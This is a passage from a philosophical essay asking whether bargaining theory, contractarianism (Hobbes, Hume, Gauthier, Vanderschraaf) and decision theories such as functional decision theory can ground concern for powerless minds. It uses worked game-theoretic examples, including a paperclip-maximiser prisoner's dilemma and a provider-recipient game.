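# Can bargaining and acausal trade ground concern for other minds?

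## The question and the concepts it needs

Philosophers and decision theorists have long asked whether an agent that pursues only its own goals has reason to respect the goals of others. One answer, from the social contract tradition that David Gauthier revived in the 1980s, is that people accept moral rules because each of them does better when everyone follows them. More recent answers appeal to trade between agents with different values, or to evidential cooperation, in which agents too far apart ever to meet still have reason to help one another because they make decisions in similar ways. Even an agent indifferent to others could accept these reasons for treating them considerately.

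Suppose a spacefaring civilisation reaches a planet whose intelligent inhabitants have almost no weapons and devote themselves to ends the visitors find pointless. The visitors are indifferent to the inhabitants and could put the planet's matter to uses they prefer. Do they have any reason to leave the inhabitants alone?

Something close to this happened in 416 BC, when Athenian envoys, backed by about 3,100 heavy infantry, demanded that the small island of Melos submit. In Thucydides's account (hosted in translation by Fordham University), the envoys refused to discuss justice, since right is "only in question between equals in power". So the Melians appealed to Athenian interests, arguing that an attack would turn every neutral city into an enemy and that the Athenians might want mercy themselves if their empire fell. The Athenians replied that neutrals on the mainland worried them little,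 and that leaving Melos independent would make them look weak to their subjects. After a siege, they killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and settled five hundred colonists on the island.

The Athenians may have miscalculated, so the episode doesn't establish what they had reason to do. But it shows that strategic reasoning can count against sparing the weak as well as for it. The Melians had little leverage, which is the ability to make another party better or worse off depending on how it treats you.

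### Cosmopolitan concern

If the visitors already had cosmopolitan concern, they would need no further argument. Cosmopolitan concern here means giving weight to the interests of other minds, whatever their kind, origin or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) describes a narrower core idea, that all human beings are, or could be, citizens of one community. Diogenes the Cynic called himself a citizen of the world in the fourth century BCE. Kant's moral community included all rational beings, and other writers based membership on the capacity for pleasure and pain, which some beings have even though they cannot reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the idea to alien and artificial minds in his wiki entry *Cosmopolitan value* (2017). A cosmopolitan in his sense accepts in advance that other beings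 may have valuable lives even when those lives are hard to understand.

Someone can give weight to a mind's interests without approving of everything it would build. Yudkowsky's stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only goal is to make more paperclips. He thinks a person who would welcome a galaxy of strange non-human civilisations could still be horrified by a galaxy of paperclips.

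One reason to look for a strategic route to such concern is doubt that there are any moral facts for the visitors to discover. Contractarians hold that moral rules are those self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage. They are sceptical of resting morality on divine will or on an ideal of human nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains. They assume only that people have preferences, reason well about satisfying them, and can gain by cooperating.

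The other motive is doubt that kindness is common among possible minds. In the comments on Nate Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that humans care at least a little about what weak creatures want, even creatures with no power at all. He imagined a weaker alien species debating whether the humans about to arrive will murder them all or let them keep a trillionth of the universe's resources. As Christiano understood Yudkowsky's view, human kindness depended on so many accidents of history that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being nice and machine-learning systems almost none. Christiano found that unconvincing. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If respect for the weak followed from good strategy, this disagreement would matter much less, because the newcomers would not have to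 be kind.

Such a derivation has to work for agents with very strange goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the relevant assumption as the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent agent could use that skill only to count the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, an agent that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. His thesis is about which agents are possible, and he doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

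The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a mind could plan superbly without being able to grasp them. Someone who believes in moral facts can therefore still wonder what reasons to offer the sand-counter.

The obvious candidate is value-neutral strategic reasoning, meaning reasoning about how to achieve one's goals that is meant to hold whatever those goals are. Bostrom himself argues that agents with widely different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, because these help achieve almost any final goal. The derivations of cosmopolitan concern are attempts to add respect for others to these shared goals.

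### A dilemma with numbers

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, once and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual story, two criminals decide whether to testify against each other. Yudkowsky objects in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) that readers sympathise with the other criminal, so the prison terms do not capture what readers actually prefer. He replaces the other criminal with a player that readers don't sympathise with, a paperclip maximiser from another universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure, and humans can make it only by working with the paperclip maximiser, which wants it for paperclips. Just before contact ends for ever, each side can grab an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the total.

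| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The humans save a billion more people, and the maximiser gains one more paperclip. If both therefore defect, they end up with a billion lives saved and one paperclip, when they could have had two billion lives and two paperclips by cooperating.

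The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which here is mutual defection. Moving from there to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party gains and nobody loses. The cooperative surplus, the parties' combined gain over the disagreement point, is a billion lives and one paperclip. Lives and paperclips have no common unit, so we can't determine by arithmetic alone whether a split is fair.

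Pareto improvement is also a weaker standard than it may sound. If the humans get three billion lives and the maximiser gets nothing, any change that helps the maximiser would mean fewer lives, so that outcome is also Pareto-optimal. The standard protects a party only to the extent that its disagreement point is decent.

Yudkowsky stipulates that the maximiser feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no pain at losing them, so any reason the humans have to cooperate with it comes from its leverage, not its welfare. Its cooperation saves two billion more human lives whichever way the humans choose. If the maximiser could not grab anything, the humans would save three billion lives by taking the extra share and two billion by leaving it, and nothing the maximiser did could alter either figure. It would want paperclips as much as before, but within this game the humans would no longer have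 a strategic reason to respect that desire.

### Three theories of rational choice

Whether the humans should cooperate in the original game depends on how a rational agent should treat the link between its own choice and the other player's. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act would cause. Suppose the maximiser cooperates with probability $c$, which the humans cannot influence. Cooperating then saves $2c$ billion lives on average and defecting saves $1 + 2c$ billion, so defecting saves a billion more whatever the value of $c$.

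Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each act by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had chosen that act. Suppose that, whatever the humans choose, they expect the maximiser to have made the same choice with probability $r$. Cooperating then has an expected value of $2r$ billion lives, and defecting has an expected value of $3(1-r) + r$, or $3 - 2r$, billion. Cooperating is better when $r$ is above three quarters. At 80 per cent, the expected value is 1.6 billion lives for cooperating and 1.4 billion for defecting. At 70 per cent the values are reversed, and the humans should defect.

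The two theories disagree most clearly when the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* favors defection even here, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too but doesn't affect what the twin does. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), twins who both cooperate get $1,000,000 each, while twins who both defect, as two causal reasoners would, get $1,000 each.

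Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Such theories are called logical decision theories. They compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one correctly shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. A twin who reasons this way cooperates, because she cannot coherently imagine the same reasoning leading one twin to cooperate and the other to defect.

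Evidential reasoners also cooperate with twins, so Yudkowsky and Soares use another case to separate the theories. In their imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The standard evidential reasoner refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. (Some refined versions of the theory permit smoking, but they also give up the evidential verdict in other cases.) The functional reasoner smokes because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. This difference matters for cooperation with strangers, because an evidential reasoner can cooperate on the basis of any reliable correlation between choices, whereas a functional reasoner needs the other party to be running, or modelling, a similar procedure. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), for example, the functional agent cooperates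 with its twin but not with a causal reasoner.

None of this is settled. Defenders of causal decision theory say that such cases simply reward irrational people. They can accept that it would be wise to develop a cooperative disposition beforehand and still deny that the cooperative act is rational. Functional decision theory still lacks a central part, an account of what depends logically on what. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

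Philosophers also dispute how many real dilemmas resemble the twin case. David Lewis argued in 1979 that each prisoner faces a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it predicted the agent would choose. José Luis Bermúdez denies this, arguing that a player in a strategic game by definition does not know the other player's choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reviews the exchange and adds that the equivalence may not hold for all agents, even if it holds for rational ones.

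A causal reasoner can still have selfish reasons to cooperate when the parties will meet again, when its reputation is at stake, or when a court can enforce the agreement. None of these reasons applies to agents nobody can ever reach, so the case for cooperating with them rests on one of the other two theories.

### Three kinds of powerlessness

People who ask whether strategy protects "the powerless" can have quite different beings in mind. Weak reasoners can understand an offer and make and keep promises, but they have no leverage over the stronger party. The planet's inhabitants fit this description. The Melians very nearly did too, and they argued about as well as anyone in their position could have.

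Sentient non-reasoners, such as animals and infants, can suffer but cannot make or follow agreements. Some have a little leverage, since a bear can hurt a hiker, but a bear cannot negotiate. If all obligations hold between parties to a contract, then torturing an animal is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* treats this consequence as a notorious difficulty for the whole tradition. Correlated choice does not obviously protect the bear either, because its behaviour does not come from reasoning about what similar reasoners will do.

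Future people can do nothing to or for the present generation, and some minds will exist only if others choose to create them. Derek Parfit imagined a woman, Mary, who can have a child in summer or in winter. A winter child will have serious ailments but a life worth living, and a summer child would be a different person. Mary chooses winter to avoid a mild inconvenience. Her choice seems wrong, yet the winter child would otherwise never have lived, and the summer child does not exist and so cannot complain. In bargaining terms, the winter child's disagreement point is never existing. If any life worth living counts as a gain over that, mutual advantage hardly limits how poor a life a creator may offer.

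A being's bargaining power can change over time. Most infants grow into people who can bargain, and a mind that someone chooses to create may become stronger than its creator.

### Good treatment and concern

A strong party can treat a weak one well without caring about it. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because cruelty might harden them towards other humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out that such a reason is for the sake of humans and gives the animal no moral status. A being has moral status only if it matters for its own sake. According to the Cambridge University Press chapter *Moral Status*, moral agents must have obligations about how to treat the being, and must have them for its sake.

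Someone facing an invasion benefits greatly from good treatment, whatever the reason for it. But strategic reasons last only as long as the circumstances behind them, and a party that spares its neighbours out of fear of reprisal can stop once it no longer fears them. Strategic reasons and values are not entirely separate, though, because strategy can give an agent a reason to acquire a value it lacked. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they will trust it enough to deal with it. Such a value might cover only the agents whose trust is worth having.

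### Two tests

Any attempt to derive concern for other minds from strategy faces two tests. The first is whether it starts without moral premises. The second is which of these the concern covers: weak reasoners, sentient beings that don't reason, or minds that exist only if others choose to create them.

The tests are in tension. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a relative of contractarianism, counts an act as wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. The theory can easily include future people, who cannot bargain, because we can still ask whether they would have grounds to object. But Scanlon assumes that moral agents want to justify themselves to others, and the sand-counter has no such wish. A theorist who drops every such assumption risks arriving at the principle John Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage", which is roughly the principle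 behind the Athenians' offer to Melos.

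## Morality as a bargain among those who can help or harm each other

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government, each free to use force against anyone else. He thought they would attack one another largely out of fear that the others would strike first, and that life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, follows a common reading of this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by keeping the right to use force, whatever the others do, but everyone would prefer general peace to general war. Contractarians see moral rules as the terms of that peace.

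People in this bargain don't have to care about each other, but they do have to be roughly equal in power. Hobbes believed they were, since even the weakest person could kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has some leverage and is worth making peace with.

Agreeing to a peace is easier than keeping it, because a party may gain by breaking the agreement. Hobbes gave this objection to a character he called the Fool, who admits that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but wonders whether breaking them might be reasonable when it pays. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) explains in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Hobbes did not trust people to keep their word without reliable enforcement, so he proposed a powerful sovereign. This solution doesn't help parties who share no government, such as the spacefaring visitors and the planet's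 inhabitants.

### Hume's powerless creatures

A century later David Hume considered what would follow without this rough equality. In section III of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species living among humans, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and that they could own nothing we chose to take. He added that we are plainly in this situation with regard to animals.

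The conclusion follows from Hume's theory of justice, which he had set out in his earlier *Treatise*. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) reconstructs that theory. Justice consists of the rules that make possession stable, let people transfer property by consent and hold them to their promises. Such a rule is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, prefers to follow it given that the others do, and does better under it than with no rule at all. Humans who can take whatever they like from the weaker species would lose by respecting its property, so the last condition fails and no convention can arise between them.

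Sugden defends Hume against the charge that this leaves the weak with no moral claims. Hume thought a father has a duty to care for his children and the rich owe the destitute a share of what they don't need. On Sugden's reading, these duties can bind as strictly as the duty to repay a debt, and differ from justice only in the feelings that give rise to them. That reading seems right, and it gives Hume's creatures some protection, but only through human sympathy. An agent that wants only to count grains of sand has no sympathy, and Hume gives it no other reason to treat them gently.

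Hume was uneasy about the real case of European settlers in the Americas. He wrote that they had been "tempted to imagine" that they stood in this relation to the native peoples, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Sugden observes that it is hard to know why Hume thought their conduct unjust as well as inhumane. Perhaps Hume meant that the settlers had misjudged the facts, since the native peoples could resist and did. But then the injustice would, strangely, have depended on the victims' ability to fight back.

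### Gauthier's project

Hume had his own version of the Fool, a "sensible knave" who expects to profit from a dishonest act without noticeably damaging the system of rules. Sugden notes that Hume does not contradict the knave. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most developed attempt to show that the knave is mistaken without appealing to a sovereign. Gauthier wanted to derive morality, understood as an impartial constraint on self-interest, from self-interest.

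Gauthier's agents maximise utility, a numerical measure of how well an outcome satisfies their own preferences. They can prefer anything and may be wholly indifferent to one another. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on his project, quotes him describing the result as "a moral theory for adults". By "adults" he meant people who no longer expect God to supply moral rules.

A large part of the theory's appeal here is that an agent's standing doesn't depend on what it wants. The theory doesn't favour humans or minds that humans find sympathetic. A paperclip maximiser with something to trade has the same standing as a person with something to trade, and no one has to decide whether paperclips are worth wanting. If the derivation worked for everyone, it would give cosmopolitans much of what they hope for.

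### Dividing the gains

The bargainers need some way to choose among the many agreements that would benefit them all. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution, which is to multiply the parties' gains over the disagreement point and choose the outcome with the largest product. He proved that no other rule meets four conditions. The rule must leave no mutual gain unclaimed, treat parties in identical positions identically, and give the same answer whatever scale measures each party's utility. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must also leave the answer unchanged.

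Suppose two parties can divide 100 units, value every unit equally, and get nothing if they disagree. If the first takes $x$, the product of their gains is $x(100-x)$, which is largest when $x=50$. Now suppose the first party would have 40 units even without an agreement. The product becomes

$$(x-40)(100-x),$$

which is largest when $x=70$. The first party gets 70 and the second 30. In effect, the first keeps its 40 and they split the remaining 60 equally. Neither party works harder or needs the units more than before, yet the second has lost 20 of them because the first can better afford to walk away.

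Gauthier preferred a rule he called minimax relative concession. Each bargainer begins by claiming the most she could gain without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. If that is a gain of $M$ and she settles for a gain of $g$, her relative concession is

$$\frac{M-g}{M},$$

the fraction of her greatest possible gain that she gives up. The parties choose the outcome that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

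Gauthier's rule agrees with Nash's in both of the divisions above, but the two can differ when one party has more to gain. Suppose two farms share 100 units of water, and the small farm can use at most 50 while the large one can use all 100. Nash's rule gives them 50 each, so the small farm concedes nothing and the large one concedes half of the most it could have had. Gauthier's rule has each farm concede a third of its maximum, which gives the small farm about 33 units and the large one about 67.

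Because the concessions are fractions, the rule needs no common unit, which helps in the dilemma between the humans and the paperclip maximiser, where nothing converts lives into paperclips. If they disagree, the humans save a billion lives and the maximiser gets one paperclip. Suppose they can agree on lotteries and each side values its goal in proportion to the amount achieved. The humans' best deal that the maximiser would still accept is a lottery with equal chances of mutual cooperation and of only the humans defecting. On average, that yields 2.5 billion lives and one paperclip. The maximiser's best deal that the humans would still accept yields an average of one billion lives and 2.5 paperclips.

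Each side could therefore gain at most 1.5 of its own units, and mutual cooperation gives each side one. Both concede a third of their maximum gain, and any other outcome would require one of them to concede more. Gauthier's rule therefore recommends mutual cooperation, and would still do so if the maximiser's gains were measured in thousands of paperclips.

### Where the bargaining starts

Because the disagreement point affects the outcome, a party may try to improve its own, or worsen the other's, before bargaining begins. Suppose masters keep 60 units of what their slaves are forced to produce, the slaves keep 5, and another 20 go to overseers. If the slaves agreed to keep working without coercion, the two groups could split the overseers' 20 units equally, leaving the masters with 70 and the slaves with 15. Both groups would gain, but once the overseers were gone, the former slaves would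 have little reason to keep to terms they had accepted only because of the overseers.

Gauthier excludes such starting points with a proviso adapted from John Locke. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?*, it forbids an agent to make other people worse off unless she would otherwise be worse off herself. People count as worse off if they fare worse than they could expect to in the other party's absence, so enslaving someone breaks the proviso but failing to help her does not. If each group would have had 20 units living alone, the bargaining starts there, and each gets 42.5 of the 85 units they can produce together.

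The proviso has nearly tripled the slaves' share, so it matters a great deal whether a self-interested agent has reason to accept it. *Morals by Convention* reports that some critics think Gauthier's supposedly rational baseline already contains a moral principle. Gauthier replies that people cannot expect others to cooperate willingly on terms that reflect earlier coercion. This reply has some force when the masters need willing workers, but none when they want only the land.

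### Why anyone would keep the bargain

To answer the Fool, Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser does whatever has the highest expected utility at the time, so she breaks an agreement whenever she expects to gain by it. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair joint plan as long as she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated, given how likely the others are to do theirs. She does this even if she could gain more by cheating. If she expects the others to cheat, she acts as a straightforward maximiser would.

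Gauthier's first argument, which Mintoff sets out, assumes that everyone can see each other's disposition. Let $c$ be the value of mutual cooperation, $d$ the lower value of mutual defection, and $s$ the share of the population who are constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser always gets $d$, because nobody will cooperate with her. A constrained maximiser can expect $sc+(1-s)d$, which is more than $d$ if there is anyone else like her. So an agent choosing a disposition purely to serve her own goals would choose constraint.

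Gauthier called real people translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are like. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use the same idea in a later model of cooperation. As examples, they mention that liars' pupils widen and that betting habits give poker players away.

Suppose exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and being exploited 0. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other with probability $m$ and cooperate. Otherwise they both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she takes him for a cooperator with probability $e$, and he exploits her. Otherwise they too both defect. Their expected payoffs are

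$$\text{constrained: } \tfrac13+\tfrac13sm-\tfrac13(1-s)e$$

$$\text{straightforward: } \tfrac13+\tfrac23se$$

The constrained maximiser gains 1/3 each time she finds a partner and loses 1/3 each time someone fools her, while the straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 from each victim. Constraint is the better disposition when $sm-(1-s)e>2se$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{m}{e}>\frac{1+s}{s}.$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, constraint is the better choice only if the chance of mutual recognition is more than three times the chance of being exploited. With a 60 per cent chance of recognition, for example, it is the better choice if the chance of being exploited is 15 per cent but not if it is 25 per cent. The ratio must exceed 11 if only a tenth of the population are constrained, and it must exceed 2 even if almost everyone is.

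Whether the argument supports constraint therefore depends on the people one deals with. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, quotes Gauthier's admission that constraint would not benefit those who practise it "in a world of Fooles". Gauthier thought it would benefit them among reasonably just people, and that a community of such people would sustain itself. But he offered only informal speculation about how well actual people can read one another.

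The model also has internal problems. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, argues that people must not only be good at detecting dispositions but also know how good everyone else is at it. Mintoff points out that two constrained maximisers might each wait for a sign that the other will cooperate, and so never start cooperating. Richmond Campbell suggests fixing this by having them look instead for a readiness to return cooperation when the other person has moved first.

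A more serious objection concerns the share $s$, which the calculation treats as fixed. But if everyone is choosing a disposition, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's calculation by allowing for constrained maximisers who exploit each other by accident. He still concludes that the argument may apply only to one rational agent joining a population of simple rule-followers.

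Even if constraint is the best disposition to have, the Fool can still ask why he should act on it once his partner has done her part, and a causal decision theorist will say that he shouldn't. Gauthier replied that a fully rational agent can reflect on her standard for making decisions and change it, and that if the new standard serves her goals better, acting on it is rational too. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that calculation alone could make anyone internalise a rule in this way. She reports that by 1993 Gauthier had given up several key parts of the theory, though not the hope of a contractarian morality.

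Whom Gauthier's constrained maximiser would cooperate with matters more to the weak than whether he wins this argument. Constraint benefits her because a partner's cooperation is worth something to her, here the difference between 2/3 and 1/3. If a being's cooperation is worth nothing to her, she has no reason to constrain herself towards it. She also has little reason to be honest with beings that are bad at spotting cheats, because a high value of $e$ makes pretence the better policy among them.

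### Who must be asked

Bargaining theory can give a share to someone who contributes nothing, if that person can stop the others from producing. Suppose Ann and Ben can produce 100 units together and nothing apart, and Cal's help would add nothing. If the law requires Cal's consent, all three get nothing unless they agree. Nash's rule maximises the product of their three gains, which add up to 100, so each gets a third.

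Suppose that Ann and Ben may go ahead without Cal. A common way to reward contributions is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If the parties join one at a time, each party's Shapley value is the average amount they add by joining, taken over every possible order. With three people there are six orders. Ann adds 100 in the three orders where Ben joins before her and nothing in the others, so she gets 50. Ben gets 50 for the same reason. Cal gets nothing because he adds nothing in any order.

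Another standard idea is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on for its own members by breaking away. If Cal received even one unit, Ann and Ben would have 99 between them and could make 100 by leaving. He therefore gets nothing in any division in the core. (The core is no kinder to Ben, since a division that gives Ann all 100 also belongs to it. Ben cannot do better on his own, and Ann has no reason to leave.)

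Cal's share depends on whether the others need his consent, not on Nash's rule being more generous than the Shapley value. If he has a veto, nothing gets produced until all three have arrived. Each person is the last to arrive in two of the six orders, so the Shapley value gives Cal a third, as Nash's rule does. If Ann and Ben use Nash's rule without him, they take 50 each and he gets nothing. Somebody has to decide whether Cal's consent is needed before any of these rules can be applied. For a contractarian, that depends on whether Ann and Ben gain anything from including him. They gain nothing, so their agreement can leave him out.

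### When nothing is left to bargain over

When there are only two parties, the weaker one may gain nothing even if it is included in the bargain. Suppose the visitors can take all 100 units of the planet's resources without help and without using up any resources of their own. The disagreement point is then 100 for the visitors and 0 for the inhabitants. There is no surplus to divide, and every unit the inhabitants keep is a loss to the visitors. Nash's rule therefore gives the inhabitants nothing, and Gauthier's fraction is undefined because its denominator, the greatest possible gain, is zero.

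A little resistance changes the result. If conquest would cost the visitors 10 units, they can expect 90 from fighting. Evenly splitting the 10 that peace would save gives the visitors 95 and the inhabitants 5. In general, if the inhabitants can impose a cost of $k$, they keep $k/2$. Useful knowledge or labour would improve their position similarly. Their capacity to suffer plays no part in the calculation, and their number matters only through its effect on $k$.

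Gauthier's proviso would forbid the conquest, since the inhabitants would have been better off if the visitors had never come. But his reason for respecting the proviso was that it makes willing cooperation possible, and visitors who can take everything do not need the inhabitants to cooperate willingly.

### A limit that Gauthier accepted

Gauthier knew that his theory left out animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities. In a passage quoted in Sugden's paper on Hume, he wrote that they "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He acknowledged that excluding them conflicts with what conventional morality regards as plain duties.

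The sentence is too broad as a claim about disability, even by Gauthier's own standard, because most people with congenital disabilities can cooperate and make agreements. The difficult case is a much smaller group, people with severe to profound intellectual disability. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter is in this group, cites Beaudry's figures in her foreword to his book *The Disabled Contract* (2021). Intellectual disability affects 2 to 3 per cent of people, and about 5 per cent of those have a severe to profound form, or between 1 and 1.5 people in every thousand.

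A contractarian can accept the exclusion without being callous. She may love a disabled child or give her savings to an animal sanctuary, and Gauthier's theory is compatible with both. The theory concerns what reason requires of people whatever they care about, and she can doubt that reason requires anyone to care about animals. She may also agree with Rawls that we should not expect any account of justice to cover all cases of right and wrong. If a critic insists that animals matter in themselves, she can reply that the theory was designed to avoid relying on moral premises of that kind.

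I find no inconsistency in that reply, but it no longer derives cosmopolitan concern from mutual advantage alone. Anyone left out of the bargain would have to rely on the affections of those who can bargain. Beaudry argues that contract theories cannot fully include everyone with a severe intellectual disability. Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who defends justice as mutual advantage, replies to such worries that its rules can at least permit protecting people who contribute nothing.

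Scanlon's contractualism treats these cases differently because it does not rest on a bargain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a contractarian justifies herself to others to get them to serve her interests, whereas Scanlon's agents value justifying themselves to others for its own sake. The strength of an objection to a principle depends on how heavy a burden it imposes, compared with the burdens the alternatives would impose on others. If Cal would starve without a few units, his objection to getting none outweighs Ann's objection to giving them up, whether or not he has a veto. Hume's creatures could also object, since they are rational and their weakness makes no difference. Scanlon gets this result by assuming that rational agents have equal moral status, which is the sort of assumption Gauthier was trying to avoid.

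## Whether mutual advantage can protect people who contribute nothing

Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves some people out, and many critics think that a theory with this result cannot be a theory of justice. Their vulnerability objection is that justice as mutual advantage gives nothing to people who contribute nothing to the cooperative surplus, although they may need its protection most. In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry complained that such theories reduce justice to prudence in dealing with people whose cooperation or restraint one needs. He thought most people expect justice to matter especially when power is very unequal.

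Allen Buchanan wrote in 1990 that theories like Gauthier's base people's claims to resources on their ability to contribute. He contrasted this with subject-centred justice, which bases at least some claims on features of the person, such as her needs, that give her no bargaining power.

Nussbaum (2003) regards social contract theories as among the strongest accounts of justice, but thinks they have trouble with people with disabilities, people in other countries and nonhuman animals. The Hedgehog Review's *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007) identifies one assumption she attacks, that the people who make the contract are also the people to whom justice applies. The two groups could differ, as they do when trustees manage money for a child. But a contractarian would still have to explain why self-interested bargainers would act as anyone's trustees.

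Few people contribute literally nothing. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) calls people vulnerable if they add less to the surplus than they need to take from it. Her argument also applies to people who pose no threat. Two musicians who live next door to each other can each contribute by keeping quiet while the other practises, but someone who could never disturb the neighbours cannot contribute in this way. Contributors and citizens are also not the same group. Eriksson cites Robert Goodin's observation that many foreigners add to a country's wealth through chains of production, while its own small children do not.

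### Dropping the contribution requirement

Vanderschraaf has developed the fullest reply. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that the objection depends on assuming that only people who can and do contribute have a claim to a share, and that the theory does not need this assumption.

His book *Strategic Justice* (2019) sets out the theory behind this reply. On this theory, justice consists of conventions that solve problems in which people's interests partly coincide and partly conflict. One of his examples is Hume's story of neighbouring farmers who would all save more of their crops if they took turns helping each other, but each doubts that the others will return the help. As with Hume's conventions, everyone does better than with no rule, and each person complies because she expects the others to restrain themselves towards her only as long as she does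 the same.

These conditions cover people who comply and people who cheat. They leave open how to treat someone with a profound disability, who may be unable to do either. Earlier theorists mostly assumed that she would get nothing. Vanderschraaf replaces this assumption with a weaker requirement, that people contribute if they can.

### The Provider-Recipient game

Vanderschraaf built a model, the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game, to show that self-interested people could live by this weaker demand. As Eriksson describes it, members of a community meet in pairs in each round. One of them, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other, the recipient. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, but rejecting it destroys the good and leaves both with nothing. An inactive recipient can do neither, so the provider could keep everything without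 immediate penalty. Roles change at random from round to round. Most members are inactive some of the time, as people are in infancy or illness, and a few are inactive all their lives.

A provider loses whatever share she gives away, but the effect on her record deters her from keeping it. A member becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent partner. Providers give half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one. A person who is always inactive never makes an offer, so she can never become guilty, and anyone who wants to stay innocent has to offer her at least half.

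A provider will keep to this rule if cheating once would gain her less than she would later lose. Let $u(x)$ be the value of a share $x$ of the good, $p$ the chance that the game continues after each round, and $L$ the average loss per round from being guilty. The expected number of further rounds is $p/(1-p)$, so the rule is an equilibrium if

$$u(1)-u(\tfrac12)\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,L.$$

Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so the whole good is worth 1 and half of it about 0.71. The provider then gains 0.29 by keeping everything. Suppose also that she provides in half the rounds and receives in the other half, and that one recipient in five is inactive. In an average ten rounds, if she is guilty, she loses 0.71 in each of the five when she receives and the four when she provides for an active partner. In the remaining round her partner is inactive, and she gains another 0.29 by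 keeping everything. Her average loss is about 0.61 a round. She therefore doesn't gain overall by cheating if she expects at least half a further round on average, which she does when the chance of another round is above about a third.

Each member can also prefer this rule to one under which providers share only with active recipients. Sharing with inactive people doesn't produce any more of the good, but it lets members insure each other against inactivity. Because the first half of the good is worth more to a person than the second, she does better if she always gets half than if she sometimes gets everything and sometimes gets nothing.

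Vanderschraaf tested this reasoning on someone with unlucky pairings, whose partners are always inactive when she is the provider. According to Eriksson, he found that she still benefits from sharing with everyone if she is inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. That figure follows if the value of a share is the square root of its size and she is always either providing or inactive. Sharing with everyone gives her half the good in every round, which is worth 0.7071. Under the narrower rule she gets 1 when she provides and 0 when she is inactive. If she is inactive for a fraction $q$ of the time, she averages $1-q$, which is less than 0.7071 when $q$ is above 0.2929. If the second half of the good were worth as much to her as the first, she would have to be inactive more than half the time to benefit.

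### A cheaper rule

Eriksson accepts that the model works but thinks Vanderschraaf left out the most important alternative, in which contributors share with everyone except people who will never contribute. Contributors would then keep all of their own insurance and have fewer people to share with.

A simpler game from Sugden makes it easy to calculate what they would save. He based it on a practice from before the welfare state, when workers in some British communities took up a collection if one of them was too sick or injured to work. To represent Vanderschraaf's idea, he added a few members who can fall sick but can never give.

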